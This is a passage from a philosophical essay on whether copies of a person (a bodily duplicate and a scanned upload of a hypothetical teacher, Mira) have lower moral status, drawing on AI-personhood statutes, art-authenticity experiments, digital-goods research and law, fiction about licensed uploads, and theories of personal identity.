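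Legal personhood is different from moral status. Corporations are legal persons, though nobody thinks it is cruel to dissolve one, and cruelty laws protect animals even though animals are not legal persons. Under the dominant scholarly theory, as Liebman describes it, a legal person is anything that holds legal rights or duties, so a legislature could in principle make almost anything a person. These statutes therefore do not prove that lawmakers think a copy would have no moral status. Even Utah could presumably ban the torture of copies, as it can ban the torture of dogs.

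The sponsors' explanations go further than the statutes. For *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Kalantry (2025) reviewed the debates in Idaho and Utah and questioned the sponsors, and concluded that they were using genetics to decide who is a person. Utah's sponsor, Walt Brooks, told her that AI might eventually show humanlike features but on basic principles would still not be a person. Nichols wrote that natural rights come from human dignity and the Creator. The Regulatory Review reports that when Ohio's sponsor was asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered that human beings bear God's image. These are claims about what kind of being can matter, so no discovery about a copy's pain would change them.

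Supporters also have a much better, practical reason. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, told Straight Arrow News in *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that companies must not be able to blame their accidents on an AI. Kalantry agrees that legal personhood for AI would be a mistake at present, because current systems have no interests of their own and injured people might end up suing a program with no money. She also describes a California law that prevents a company from defending itself by claiming that its AI acted autonomously. A state can therefore hold companies responsible without deciding in advance that nothing artificial will ever matter morally.

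Kalantry prefers a theory by the legal scholar Jessica Berg, under which personhood depends partly on a being's interests. To be a natural person, on Berg's theory, a being must be biologically human and born alive. Anything else may qualify as a juridical person, as corporations do, if it has morally relevant interests such as avoiding suffering, or if society benefits. The scanned copy could qualify in this way if it turned out to feel pain. Oddly, the bodily duplicate might also be a juridical person, since nobody gave birth to it. Berg allows the law to limit a juridical person's rights to protect natural persons, so the duplicate could have fewer rights than Mira because it was assembled. The theory is more favorable to copies than Utah's list, but it still makes a being's status depend partly on birth, which the ontogeny principle would not allow.

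Legal definitions of "person" have excluded people before. Katherine Forrest, a lawyer, told Straight Arrow News that early American law gave full rights only to white men who owned enough property, and fewer rights to women and people of colour. Those laws excluded people who obviously had feelings, whereas the new ones exclude machines that, on present evidence, probably feel nothing. The new laws also exclude rivers and atmospheric gases, because their sponsors were often fighting environmentalists. The Regulatory Review objects that none of the new laws has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing the science. It suggests a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to vote again, or a review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed.

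Without such a provision, a Utah judge could not recognise Mira's scanned copy as a person even if it proved conclusively that it suffered. Its makers would gain nothing by proving that it was not a copy of anyone, because the statute would also exclude an original mind on the same computer.

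## Why people prize an original over a perfect copy

Suppose a museum owns a Vermeer and a forgery that matches it down to the cracks in the paint. A mover mixes them up, and no expert can tell which is which. The curators would pay a great deal to find out, and nobody would call them prejudiced for caring. So at least one preference for originals over perfect copies seems reasonable. Someone who ranks Mira's bodily duplicate below her can argue that he is only treating people the way museums treat paintings.

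A picture's price can depend enormously on its history. *The Disciples at Emmaus* sold as a Vermeer in 1937 and lost most of its value once people learned that Han van Meegeren had painted it, though the canvas had not changed, as Jarrett (2012) recalls in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*. Van Meegeren made up the picture rather than copying an existing Vermeer, and he lied about who had painted it, so part of what people minded was the lie. A copy with an honest label deceives nobody, and Mira's duplicate need not pretend to be her. If copies as such are inferior, it must be for some reason other than fraud.

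### Aura, achievement and spelling

The German critic Walter Benjamin, writing about photography and film in the 1930s, thought that even a perfect reproduction lacks the original's presence at one place and time. An original painting has aged, hung in certain rooms and passed from owner to owner. Benjamin used the word "aura" for the authority an original has because of this unique existence, and he thought mass reproduction was wearing it away. He also partly welcomed the loss, because he linked aura to ritual and saw political promise in art that anyone could reproduce. Psychologists sometimes explain the appeal of originals as a belief in magical contagion. A reader complained in the Yale Daily News' *On the value of art* (2014) that this explanation misses Benjamin's point, because aura concerns an encounter between a unique viewer and a unique object.

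The philosopher Denis Dutton focused more on how the object was made. He argued that people judge even a painting as a kind of performance, according to a summary by the psychologist George Newman quoted by the arts organisation a-n. If a listener marvels at a pianist's speed and then learns that an engineer sped up the recording, the sounds are the same, but nobody played that fast. Similarly, someone who copies a Vermeer stroke by stroke may have a steady hand, but he did not have to decide what to paint or where the light should fall. In Dutton's view, the original is worth more because it is a greater achievement.

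In *Languages of Art* (1968), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why people can forge paintings but not novels. Any printing of *Emma* with every word right is as much *Emma* as any other copy. Goodman called such works allographic and included musical scores among them. He called paintings autographic, meaning that even the most exact duplicate is not the genuine work. He explained that a text has a spelling and a painting does not. Anyone can check a copy of *Emma* letter by letter without asking where it came from, but only a painting's history can identify it as the original. A forger can still fake the manuscript of a novel, because a manuscript is a particular object.

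If a person is like a painting, Mira's duplicate is not Mira, but if a person is like a novel, the duplicate is as genuinely Mira as she is. Counting as Mira could easily leave the duplicate worse off, because people don't mourn a burnt paperback when they can buy another copy. Goodman's distinction is about which objects count as the same work, not how to treat them. Digital files, whose copies also count as the same work, raise further problems.

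Some philosophers deny that a picture's history affects its aesthetic value. *Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly* describes Gregory Currie's thesis that a copy is as good aesthetically as the original if nobody could perceive a difference between them. Currie sets forgery and deception aside. Auction prices are poor evidence against his thesis. The legal scholar Adler (2023) argues that the art market depends on a "norm of authenticity" that is often arbitrary and amounts to a fiction everyone has agreed on. The street artist Banksy once had a vendor sell his canvases in New York, where passers-by saw the same pictures a collector would have seen but weren't told who made them. Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy* reports that the first sale took four hours and that two canvases went for $30 each, though each was worth at least $150,000 on the art market.

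### Experiments on duplicated objects

In *Art and Authenticity* (2012), the psychologists Newman and Bloom report five experiments on two possible reasons why people care about originals. One is performance, which is close to Dutton's view. The other is contagion, the belief that physical contact leaves something of a person behind in an object.

In one of these experiments, which Jarrett describes, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half read that two artists had happened to paint the same scene, and the others read that the second artist had copied the first painting. People who believed in the coincidence tended to value the paintings about equally. Those who believed in the copying valued the second painting especially low and the first especially high.

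The second painting lost value because it was a copy, not merely because it came second. The most natural explanation is that the copyist gets less credit, since another artist had already done the inventing. The experiment resembles the case of Ines and Olga, the two identical women of whom only Ines is a copy. If people judged the women as they judged the paintings, they would value Ines less than Olga. But although the engineers who built Ines may deserve less credit than those who designed Olga, that gives nobody a reason to treat Ines herself worse.

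The last experiment tested contagion by having 256 participants read about either a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making a piece of furniture. They rated the bronze much more highly if the sculptor had worked on it with his own hands than if machinery had done most of the work, and this difference was larger when he made only one. Hands-on work made far less difference to ratings of the furniture.

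How much people care about such contact seems to depend on where they live. In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014) asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine a machine that makes an exact copy of anything put inside it. Each person judged one object: a famous artist's painting, a sweater that had belonged to President Kennedy, a dinosaur bone or a moon rock. They said how much the original and the duplicate were worth, how much they would like to own each, and whether each belonged in a museum. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 100.

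| Average score | US: original | US: duplicate | India: original | India: duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

American and Indian respondents did not differ significantly in how much more they valued the original bone and rock. For the painting and the sweater, the Americans had a much stronger preference for the original, and the Indian respondents' preference for the real sweater was too small to rule out chance. Gjersoe and colleagues think the countries differed because American culture puts more weight on the individual. The Indian respondents may also have cared less about the sweater because it had belonged to an American president, so a second study of 609 people used a sweater belonging to each respondent's favourite living celebrity. This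 time the Indian respondents also clearly preferred the original, but the gap between the countries remained.

The participants all answered online questions about imaginary objects, and they came from only two countries. Still, the results are evidence against treating the preference for originals as a direct perception of what originals are worth in themselves. They do not show that a bodily duplicate would matter more in Mumbai than in Chicago.

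The preference for originals starts early in life, at least in Britain. Hood and Bloom (2008), in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, showed children aged three to six a machine that seemed to copy objects. The children were less willing to accept a duplicate of the toy or blanket they slept with than of another favourite toy. A quarter refused to let the machine copy the object they slept with, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back.

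In a second study, six-year-olds saw the machine copy a metal goblet. Those told that the goblet was special because it was made of precious metal thought the copy was worth just as much. Those told that it had once belonged to the Queen often valued the original more. The children accepted a duplicate when they valued the object for its material, but resisted it when they valued the object for its history with a particular person, whether the Queen or themselves, so they were not simply suspicious of copies.

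### A duplicated hamster and a painting called *Dawn*

In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom (2012) put a live hamster in the copying machine. According to Hood's account in HuffPost, the experimenters told five- and six-year-olds that the hamster had swallowed a marble and had a blue heart and a broken back tooth. They also whispered the child's name to the hamster, showed it a picture the child had drawn and had the child tickle it. Then the machine buzzed, and there were two hamsters. The experimenters asked whether each one had the marble, the tooth and the heart, and whether it remembered the name, the picture and the tickling.

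Asked whether a copied hamster had the original's bodily properties and memories, about a third of the children thought the copying had failed and the second hamster had neither. The rest were more likely to say that it had the bodily properties than the memories. The children thought the events recorded by a digital camera were more likely to carry over to a copy than a hamster's memories were. According to Scientific American's *Children's Intuitions on Mind-Body Dualism Emerge Early*, about half denied that the hamster's memories carried over, and this rose to about 70% when the original had a name.

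The doubters were right about the second hamster, which was a littermate and not a copy. But they would have been wrong about Mira's bodily duplicate, whose brain would contain the traces of everything that had happened to her. If adults keep some of this childhood habit, they may underestimate how much of Mira's mind her duplicate has, especially if they know and love her. The study does not show that the children would have treated the second hamster worse, because the questions were about what it remembered, and a hamster can feel pain without those memories.

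Adults seem to think about artworks partly as they think about people. *Are artworks more like people than artifacts?* (Newman, Bartels and Smith, 2014) describes two studies. In the first, 37 participants judged whether a duplicate was a continuation of the original. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* reports that they were less likely to say so of an artwork than of a tool, though more likely if the artist had made the duplicate himself. Yale Daily News summarised the findings as placing artworks somewhere between humans and tools.

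The second study asked 303 adults about a painting called *Dawn*. In the version that Labroots (2014) quotes, mould is damaging the painting in a New York gallery, so the gallery hires another artist in Chicago to make an identical copy. The mould then destroys the original. Participants rated whether the remaining painting was *Dawn*, on a scale from 0 (it was) to 100 (it was not). The story varied in how creative the original was, how attached its owner was to it, and whether the artist had painted it himself. This last detail mattered most. People were more likely to say that *Dawn* was gone when the artist had painted it himself, and some explained that he had put his heart and soul into it.

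Participants judged only whether the surviving painting was the very same one, so they could think that *Dawn* was gone and still find the Chicago picture beautiful. Newman stressed, in Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions*, that the results show what people think makes originals valuable, not what really does.

Arguing from paintings to people has a further difficulty. If people value an original painting partly because they think of it as something like a person, their reaction to paintings is not independent evidence about persons, because it may just reflect their attitude to persons.

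### Attitudes to uploaded people

Research on attitudes to uploading has mostly been about whether people approve of the procedure. In a 2018 paper, Michael Laakasuo and colleagues found that people who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters and who cared more about purity tended to disapprove, while people who knew a lot of science fiction tended to approve. But someone can disapprove of a scientist who uploads himself without thinking it is acceptable to hurt the resulting mind.

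The method of uploading also affects what people tend to think of the result. Brown (2024), in *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, defends the view that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely linked to them, provided the link is close enough. He concludes that a person could survive an upload that destroys the brain or gradually replaces it, but that if the brain survives, the upload is arguably just a duplicate. On this view, if the scanner had killed Mira, her scanned copy might have been Mira, but because she survived, it is somebody else. The program and its feelings would be the same in both cases, so Mira's survival may determine who the copy is, but not how much a burn would hurt it.

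### Who loses when a copy takes the original's place

If the museum burned its Vermeer and hung the forgery in its place, visitors and art historians would lose something, but the painting wouldn't, because nothing ever mattered to it. Some philosophers think a great painting is valuable in itself and not only for the pleasure it gives, but even they don't have to hold that we should spare it for its own sake, as we would a person. Nothing matters to the forgery either, so a curator can put it in the basement without wronging it, but putting Mira's duplicate there would imprison someone.

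Kamm (2000), in *Cloning and Harm to Offspring*, explains why a person is not replaceable in the way an object might be. She asks readers to imagine that they are wrong about how they came to exist and are clones of a single parent, with everything else about them unchanged. Kamm does not think their rights would change dramatically. She then supposes that someone will kill her and replace her with a being that has all her genes and traits. The replacement would not significantly compensate her for losing her life, since "I would not be replaceable to myself." Even if everyone else cared only about her traits and would happily accept the replacement, she thinks her right to life would be as strong as anybody's.

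Kamm was writing about clones, but she allowed for doubles that match the original in every trait, and her argument applies to the double as much as to the original. Suppose Mira's duplicate needs a dangerous operation. Her friends would grieve less if it died than if they had no Mira left, but the duplicate would still lose its only life. A surgeon who took less care because there was another Mira would be confusing the duplicate's value to her friends with the value of its life to the duplicate.

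Philosophers who follow Derek Parfit would question Kamm's starting point. Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, roughly that someone in the future has one's memories, character and plans, and that being the same individual does not matter in itself. On this view, an exact replacement might compensate Kamm for a great deal, and death might be less bad for a person with a copy. But if Mira and her duplicate are each a good enough replacement for the other, the loss is smaller for both of them, at least while they remain alike, so nobody has a reason to let the duplicate die and save Mira. Nor would this view excuse hurting either of them, because having a duplicate does not lessen a person's pain.

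The argument depends on the copy being someone. If the trained imitation has no experiences and wants nothing, it can't be irreplaceable to itself, and like the painting, it would matter only for its value to other people. Mira's family might treasure it when she dies, or find it unbearable and switch it off.

### Whether history can make a person worth more

Someone who still prefers originals can reply that an original may have value beyond its worth to others. The real Vermeer may be better than the forgery even if nobody ever finds out which is which. Kamm grants that origin sometimes matters to value. In her example, a Degas drawing is valuable partly because it expresses his view of nature and did not come from the random movements of a monkey. Someone who prefers originals can then ask why history could not also add value to a person.

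One answer is that the drawing gets its value from the artist. Newman (2013), in *The duality of art*, suggests that people evaluate artworks as extensions of individuals, whether they are thinking of the artist's mind or touch. A Degas is precious because Degas made it, but Degas's own worth did not depend on who had made him. People also treasure a president's sweater because a president wore it, and if Mira's duplicate became president, they would treasure its sweaters too. In these cases things get their value from persons, so it is a mistake to value a person less for lacking that kind of value.

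This answer does not cover every case. Moon rocks and dinosaur bones gain value from where they have been, without any person's involvement, and people might value one another in a similar way. More people would queue to meet an astronaut who had walked on the moon than to meet a duplicate who only remembered it. That preference is not foolish. *The Vanity of Small Differences* argues that contagion is not clearly an irrational influence on judgments about art, even if it has its roots in magical thinking, and it seems just as reasonable for contagion to influence whom we want to meet.

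But having a history is not enough to make something especially valuable. The Creativity Post's *The Value of Authenticity and Irreplaceability* points out that everything is in some sense irreplaceable, and that this is not obviously significant. Even a paper clip has a unique past. Someone who thinks Mira's past raises her moral status needs to say which part of it does. Her achievements are the obvious candidate, since she has taught chemistry for years while her duplicate only remembers teaching it. She should get the credit for that, but people do not ordinarily think that a celebrated teacher has a stronger right not to suffer than a new one.

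People may also prize an original because it is rare. *Synthetic Life and the Value of Life* asks whether life would lose some of its value if people learned to create it artificially, much as a work of art might if someone mass-produced it. But if people were valuable because they were rare, copying Mira would reduce her value as well as the copy's, since each would be one of two. Identical twins would also count for a little less than other people, which hardly anyone believes.

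Even if one of these arguments works, and Mira's history gives her extra worth that her duplicate lacks, the duplicate's own worth is no lower. Suppose every person gets 100 points for being able to think, feel and care about the future, and Mira gets 5 more for her past. The duplicate still has 100, as it would if Mira had never existed. Mira's extra points add to what people owe her, but they don't weaken the duplicate's claim not to suffer, which rests on what it can feel. The examples of the Vermeer and the moon rock provide no reason to give the duplicate only 20 points because it is a copy.

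Extra credit for the original's history could matter only when people had to choose between the original and the copy. If a sinking ship had one free seat in its lifeboat, the captain might give it to Mira rather than her duplicate because Mira was the original. To be consistent, he would also have to prefer a decorated explorer to a shy nineteen-year-old who had never travelled, and most people would rather he drew lots. Even if he did rank people by their histories, and a second seat turned up, he would have no reason to give the duplicate less water.

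## The lower status of digital books, films and games

Mira owns the same detective novel as a paperback and an e-book. By Goodman's test, a copy of a novel is genuine if the words are right, so the e-book lacks nothing that belongs to the work. Yet she paid less for it, she can't sell it, and the shop may be able to take it back. Someone who ranks copied minds below originals might prefer this example to the Vermeer forgery. The forgery lacks something because Vermeer didn't paint it, but people give the e-book a lower status even though it contains the whole novel.

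Mira's paperback is also a copy, one of thousands printed, and nobody thinks less of it for that. A novel published only online has no printed original, and people treat it like any other e-book. So e-books have a lower standing because they are digital and because of the terms on which shops sell them, not because they are copies. Of Mira's own copies, only the scanned one resembles the e-book. The bodily duplicate corresponds to the paperback, so the example gives no reason to rank it lower.

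### What people pay for a file

*Digital Goods Are Valued Less Than Physical Goods* (Atasoy and Morewedge, 2018) reports five experiments on this preference. In the first, 86 tourists at the Old North Church in Boston posed with a research assistant dressed as Paul Revere, a hero of the American Revolution. The researchers randomly gave each tourist either an instant print or a digital photograph sent by email. The tourists could pay any amount, including nothing, to the foundation that maintains the church. They paid before they could examine the picture, so its quality could not affect the amount. Both groups guessed that a photograph cost about $2.90 to produce, and neither kind had any resale value because none of the tourists was famous.

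In two of the other experiments, people stated the most they would pay for an item. In one, 401 online participants considered a Harry Potter book or a Batman film. In the other, 275 business students considered a textbook for a course they were taking, and the researchers told them nobody would want it second-hand.

| | Physical | Digital |
|---|---|---|
| Souvenir photograph (median donation) | $3.00 | $1.00 |
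| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* (average maximum price) | $9.59 | $6.94 |
| *The Dark Knight* (average maximum price) | $8.98 | $5.07 |
| Textbook, to buy (average maximum price) | $87.81 | $44.90 |
| Textbook, to rent for 180 days (average maximum price) | $58.97 | $47.17 |

Atasoy and Morewedge explain the gap mainly by psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing is one's own. People can touch and move a physical object, which makes them feel in control of it. They come to connect it with themselves, and since most people think well of themselves, they think better of the object too. Participants who considered the book or the film expected to feel more ownership of a physical version (6.04 on a seven-point scale) than of a digital one (4.69), though they expected to enjoy both equally.

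The textbook results fit this explanation. People don't expect a rented book to feel like their own, and the difference between what students would pay to rent a printed textbook and a digital one was small enough to be chance. They would also pay no more to buy the digital textbook than to rent it for half a year, which suggests that buying a file felt much like borrowing it. In one of the two remaining experiments, people preferred a *Star Wars* DVD to a download only if they identified fairly strongly with the series. In the other, the feeling of ownership mattered more to people who like to be in control.

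But that feeling explains only part of the difference. For the book and the film together, people would pay $3.34 more for the physical version, and psychological ownership accounted for $0.96 of this in the statistical analysis. Atasoy and Morewedge accept that other factors must contribute. People paid real money only for the photographs.

Later studies have extended this work more than they have repeated it. *Physical or digital media* (2023) examined the same feeling of ownership among comic-book readers and collectors. Medical Xpress (2024), reporting on research by Rebecca Mardon and colleagues, suggested that digital possessions would feel more like one's own if companies updated them less often and let readers pass a finished e-book to a friend. *Let's (NOT) get physical* (Fang, Qi Kang and colleagues, 2025) reported six online experiments on limited-edition digital goods, such as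 virtual trainers and handbags. People were keener to buy them when no physical version was on sale, because the digital item then seemed more special and more their own. So people can feel strongly about owning a rare digital item, though less so if others can get something better.

### Why a download has no second-hand shop

The law also gives buyers of digital goods fewer rights than buyers of physical ones. In *The Second Circuit Shuts Down Resale of Digital Music Files*, Rich and Zeitlin (2018) explain the American rule for physical goods. Someone who buys a CD owns the disc but not the songs on it. Only the copyright owner may make more copies, but can't stop the buyer from selling the disc or giving it away. Second-hand bookshops depend on this right to resell, which lawyers call the right of first sale.

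Suppose Mira wants to sell a song she downloaded. Handing over a CD creates no new disc, but sending a file creates a new copy on the buyer's computer, and only the copyright owner may make new copies. If she then deletes her own file, one copy remains, as with the CD, but she has already made the second.

The company ReDigi tried to get round this with software that removed the seller's file as it sent the data to ReDigi's server. Capitol Records and other music companies sued. The trial court's agreed judgment awarded them $3.5 million and ordered ReDigi to stop (U.S. Copyright Office, 2018). The appeals court upheld the finding of infringement in December 2018, ruling that each resale involved at least one unauthorised reproduction (Justia, *Capitol Records, LLC v. ReDigi Inc*, 2018).

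The European Union's Court of Justice has allowed the resale of some digital files but not others. In *UsedSoft* (2012), it held that a customer who had paid for permanent use of a downloaded computer program could resell it, provided they made their own copy unusable. In *Tom Kabinet* (2019), it refused to extend this to e-books, which left their owners with weaker rights than owners of printed books. One of its reasons was that an e-book does not wear out, so a used one is a perfect substitute for a new one and a second-hand market would hurt authors more than the trade in worn paperbacks does.

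This question doesn't arise for most buyers, because the shop's terms describe the sale as a licence, which is permission to use the file under certain conditions. The licence usually forbids passing the file on and may let the shop withdraw access. Since January 2025, a California law has required sellers who use words such as "buy" for these goods either to get the customer to acknowledge receiving a licence or to state clearly that the sale is one. The law exempts goods that the seller cannot take back, such as a file the customer can download and keep offline permanently. It doesn't give buyers ownership of the goods it covers.

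Games have caused the biggest dispute, because many stop working when the publisher turns off its servers. *Stop Killing Videogames* (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026) recounts how campaigners asked the EU to make publishers leave games playable when support ends, after Ubisoft shut down its racing game *The Crew* in 2024. Their petition gathered over 1.29 million valid signatures (European Commission, 2026). On 16 June 2026 the Commission declined to propose a law and promised talks with consumers and publishers by the end of the year. It cited intellectual property, costs to publishers and the security risks of unsupported software (*Stop Killing Games campaign falls short as EU rejects proposal*, The Express Tribune, 2026). A voluntary code under discussion would not require publishers to release an offline mode or tools for running private servers.

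The campaign then tried to get its demand into the Digital Fairness Act, a wider consumer law, as Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026) reported. The Commission published its proposal for that law on 11 November. Lewis Silkin's *Come On Now, Play Fair* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists main measures covering matters such as virtual currencies and addictive design, none of which would keep a discontinued game playable. The proposal imposes no duties yet, and the public can comment until at least 14 January 2027, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Have your say* (2026). Campaigners therefore still have time to seek an amendment.

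### The complaints of a customer

Suppose the engineers who scanned Mira sell licences to run a copy of her at home as a chemistry tutor, and the copy feels what she would feel. A family that bought a licence could make all the usual complaints about digital goods.

Suppose a family licenses a copied mind to tutor their daughter. Once she has passed her exam, they can't sell the tutor to the family next door, so the licence is worth less to them than one they could resell. But a right to resell would do nothing for the copy except expose it to sale to whoever paid most. Enslaved people often fetched high prices at resale, and this did not raise their standing.

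The company might also shut down the server, which would deprive the family of a tutor and might kill the copy. This complaint does concern the copy itself, because someone else can easily switch it off. But a hospital patient on a ventilator also depends on a machine that other people control, and nobody thinks the patient matters less for that. If anything, the hospital has to be more careful about who can turn the machine off.

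A family paying to license a copied mind might ask why the licence is so expensive when another copy would cost the company only some storage and electricity. That is a fair question about the price, but the cost of making someone is a poor guide to how much they matter. A child whose parents spent their savings on fertility treatment doesn't matter more than an unplanned child.

The family can't hold the tutor or put it on a shelf. Mira's mother might mind this kind of lack more, because she can't hug the copy, and the copy might miss that as much as she does. A son who emigrates and can only phone home is in much the same position, and he loses no moral status. The experiments also suggest that people pay more for physical objects partly because they can control them. If a buyer wanted the scanned copy to have a body so that it would be easier to control, the copy would have good reason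 to object.

Finally, a collector might prefer a signed first edition to an e-book because the author has handled it. The scanned copy has a closer link to a person than most digital goods do, because the scanner recorded Mira's own brain. If such a link made something precious, the copy ought to be worth more than any sweater she had worn. But this would give only people who cared about Mira a reason to treasure the copy, and it would still need protection from those who didn't.

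Most of these complaints are about what an owner gets for their money. They assume that a family can own the copy, which people who defend its moral status deny, and the fact that engineers made it does not settle the question. If the scanned copy feels nothing, the complaints may all be justified, and it is a product sold on bad terms. The same goes for the trained imitation, which Mira's relatives might reasonably want to keep on their own disk so that no company could delete it. But if a copy can suffer, the low price of a licence reflects only how little the buyer gets and does not justify treating the copy worse.

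### Two stories about licensed people

The short story "Lena" (2021), by the British writer qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about the first working upload of a human brain. The upload, a file known as MMAcevedo, is of a neurology student named Miguel Acevedo. At first he has some control over who may run it. Then copies spread without his permission, and American courts rule that he has no right to decide how others use them. Researchers and companies run the file for experiments and dull work. The article describes in an even tone how cooperative it is, which methods keep it working and how soon its mental health breaks down. The story is named after a photograph of a model, which engineers used for decades as a standard test image.

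MMAcevedo's users have nearly everything that buyers of e-books ask for. They can copy the file, share it and keep it for ever, and no company can turn it off. These freedoms do not help the copied man, who wakes up each time the file is run believing that he has just taken part in a scientific triumph.

In *Upload*, a comedy series that Amazon launched in 2020, a company called Horizen runs a luxurious digital afterlife named Lakeview on strict terms. Nathan Brown, a young programmer, wakes up there after a car crash. His girlfriend pays for his account, which gives her power over his new life. Small comforts cost extra. The poorest residents have a plan with two gigabytes of data a month, much like a phone plan, and when they use it up they freeze until the next month begins.

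Running a copy costs money, and a copy that earns wages could reasonably pay for its own server, so Horizen could reply that its residents are tenants. But a tenant who loses a flat can look for another one. If the licence forbids anyone else to run the copy, it depends on Horizen for everything it needs to stay conscious. A right to move to another host would help a great deal, as long as the copy held that right and not the customer.

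Consumer law would be a poor substitute for such a right. Under a rule like California's, a shop could sell the family a licence to Mira's copy as long as it made clear that this was not an ordinary purchase. The campaign's demand about games would let the family keep running their tutor if the company closed, but it might also put the copy in Acevedo's position, where any number of customers could start it and it could not refuse. Unlike a game, a person would have to be asked whether they wanted to continue before anyone decided to keep the server on or turn it off.

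### When another copy costs almost nothing

The low cost of making another copy supports a better argument, which doesn't depend on anyone owning the copy. If Mira drops her e-reader in the bath, she can buy a new one and download the novel again, but if the only manuscript of an unpublished novel burns, the novel is gone. So how much is lost when one copy is destroyed depends on how many others there are and how easily people can make more. An opponent can say the same about minds. If the company can start another scanned copy with the same memories, character and plans for a few pence, perhaps it destroys very little by deleting one.

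The argument is most persuasive just after copying. If the company starts two copies from one file and deletes one of them a second later, the other still has almost all of the deleted copy's memories and desires. Kamm would object that the deleted copy was not replaceable to itself, but a follower of Parfit could answer that it lost very little, and that answer is hard to rule out. But as with the bodily duplicate, the same reasoning would also make Mira's death less of a loss, and it would not excuse hurting anyone.

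Abundance could still make people careless with copies. Atasoy and Morewedge suggest that people may think digital piracy does less harm than theft because they value files less than objects. MSI's *Why Digital Goods Are Valued Less Than Physical Goods*, an announcement of a talk by Morewedge, mentions three further studies in which people judged the theft of digital goods less blameworthy. This makes some sense for a pirated novel, since the shop still has its file. People who thought of copied minds the same way might delete one as casually as a film they have finished watching.

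An e-book also stays the same however often Mira reads it, but a copied mind changes as it lives. Suppose the family's tutor started work in September. By June it knows that the daughter panics when she sees a fraction, it has quarrelled and made up with her father over homework, and it has begun to write a textbook. The company can supply any number of cheap tutors from the original file, but none of them will remember that year. Deleting this tutor without a backup would therefore be more like burning the unpublished manuscript than losing an e-book. The company could save a newer file every night, but whether a backup makes deletion less bad is a further question.

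## What a copy inherits from the original and what it does not

A copy may have nothing of its own, even if it is nobody's property. Suppose engineers scan Mira's brain on Monday morning and start the copy that afternoon. Mira is unharmed and walks home to her husband, Tomas, and the flat she bought. She has promised her friend Petra to coach Petra's daughter for a chemistry exam in June. Six years ago she also took £2,000 from a school trip fund, and nobody noticed. The copy remembers the wedding, the mortgage payments, the promise and taking the money just as she does. Assume that it also has her feelings, because without feelings it could hardly miss Tomas.

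The marriage and the flat are benefits, and the promise and the theft are burdens. Who has them on Monday evening seems to depend on who is Mira, and philosophers give several answers.

### Who is Mira on Monday evening

On the bodily view, a person lasts as long as her body does. The woman who walked home is therefore Mira, so she is married to Tomas, owns the flat, owes Petra the lessons and committed the theft. None of this is true of the copy, which is a few hours old.

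On the psychological view, a later person is Mira if that person's memories, beliefs, intentions and character come from Mira's in the right way. The woman meets this condition, and so does the copy if scanning counts as a right way. But they cannot both be Mira, because they would then be the same person, and one is eating dinner while the other is in a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes two solutions. The more common one adds that a later person is Mira only if nobody else has the same link to her. Applied strictly, this rule means that Mira ceased to exist on Monday afternoon because someone across town started running the copy. Tomas is then a widower, the woman having dinner with him is not Mira, and nobody holds any of the four claims.

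David Lewis proposed the other solution, that there were two people all along. They shared one body and every thought until Monday, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. If so, Tomas unknowingly married two women, and both of them stole the money. A psychological theorist who dislikes both results can insist that the same brain must carry the memories forward, and the theory then agrees with the bodily view about Monday.

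The closest continuer view, which Robert Nozick proposed and Brown applies to uploads, avoids the tie. On this view, Mira is the candidate most closely linked to the earlier Mira, if the link is close enough. The woman has Mira's mind and body and the copy has only the mind, so the woman is Mira and has all four claims. As Chalmers notes, some people find it unacceptable that a being's identity could depend on whether a rival exists. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, replies that Nozick's view is a theory of what persons are, not just a practical way of using the word "person", and that on this theory identity depends partly on outside facts.

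Parfit thought that what matters in survival is that one's psychology continues, not that one remains the same individual. He imagines that a machine builds a Replica of him on Mars while leaving him alive on Earth, where he will soon die of a heart attack. The Replica feels nothing when he pinches himself, and it will live for another forty years. Parfit thought this prospect was about as good as ordinary survival, though most people would find it almost as bad as ordinary death. If Mira's claims follow her psychology, she and the copy both have a stake in all four, although Parfit's view is not a rule for dividing property.

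Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, suggests that the word "person" is ambiguous because it can mean either a type or one of its tokens. If "the" appears twenty times on a page, there are twenty tokens of one type. The woman at home is the same type and the same token as the Mira of last week, whereas the copy is only the same type, so the woman at home has the stronger claim to be Mira.

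Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that if minds can be uploaded at all, the original has no special claim to be the person. A fax machine sends only the information on a sheet of paper, and the sheet itself stays behind. A person could likewise be sent only if she were information, like the text of a novel. Every copy would then have an equal claim to be her, whichever came first. Goldwater takes no stand on whether people are information, and he points out that the leading theories of identity assume they are not.

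The comparison with a novel is less helpful for deciding who gets what, because two printed copies of *Hamlet* never need the same thing. Tomas exchanged vows with one particular woman. If he had married the type, he would have committed himself in advance to any number of people he had never met. So someone who accepts that Mira and the copy are both Mira in Walker's sense must still decide which of them is married to Tomas.

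### If the scan kills Mira

The answers change if the scan destroys Mira's brain, because she and the copy no longer have competing claims. On the bodily view, she is dead, Tomas is a widower and the flat goes to her heirs. On most of the other views, the copy has the stronger claim.

| View | Who has the four claims if Mira lives | Who has them if the scan kills her |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily continuity | Mira | Nobody |
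| Psychological continuity, with at most one successor | Nobody, if scanning counts as continuity | The copy, if scanning counts |
| Psychological continuity, with two people all along | Both | The copy |
| Closest continuer | Mira | The copy, if it is close enough |
| Parfit's view, if claims follow psychology | Both have a stake | The copy |
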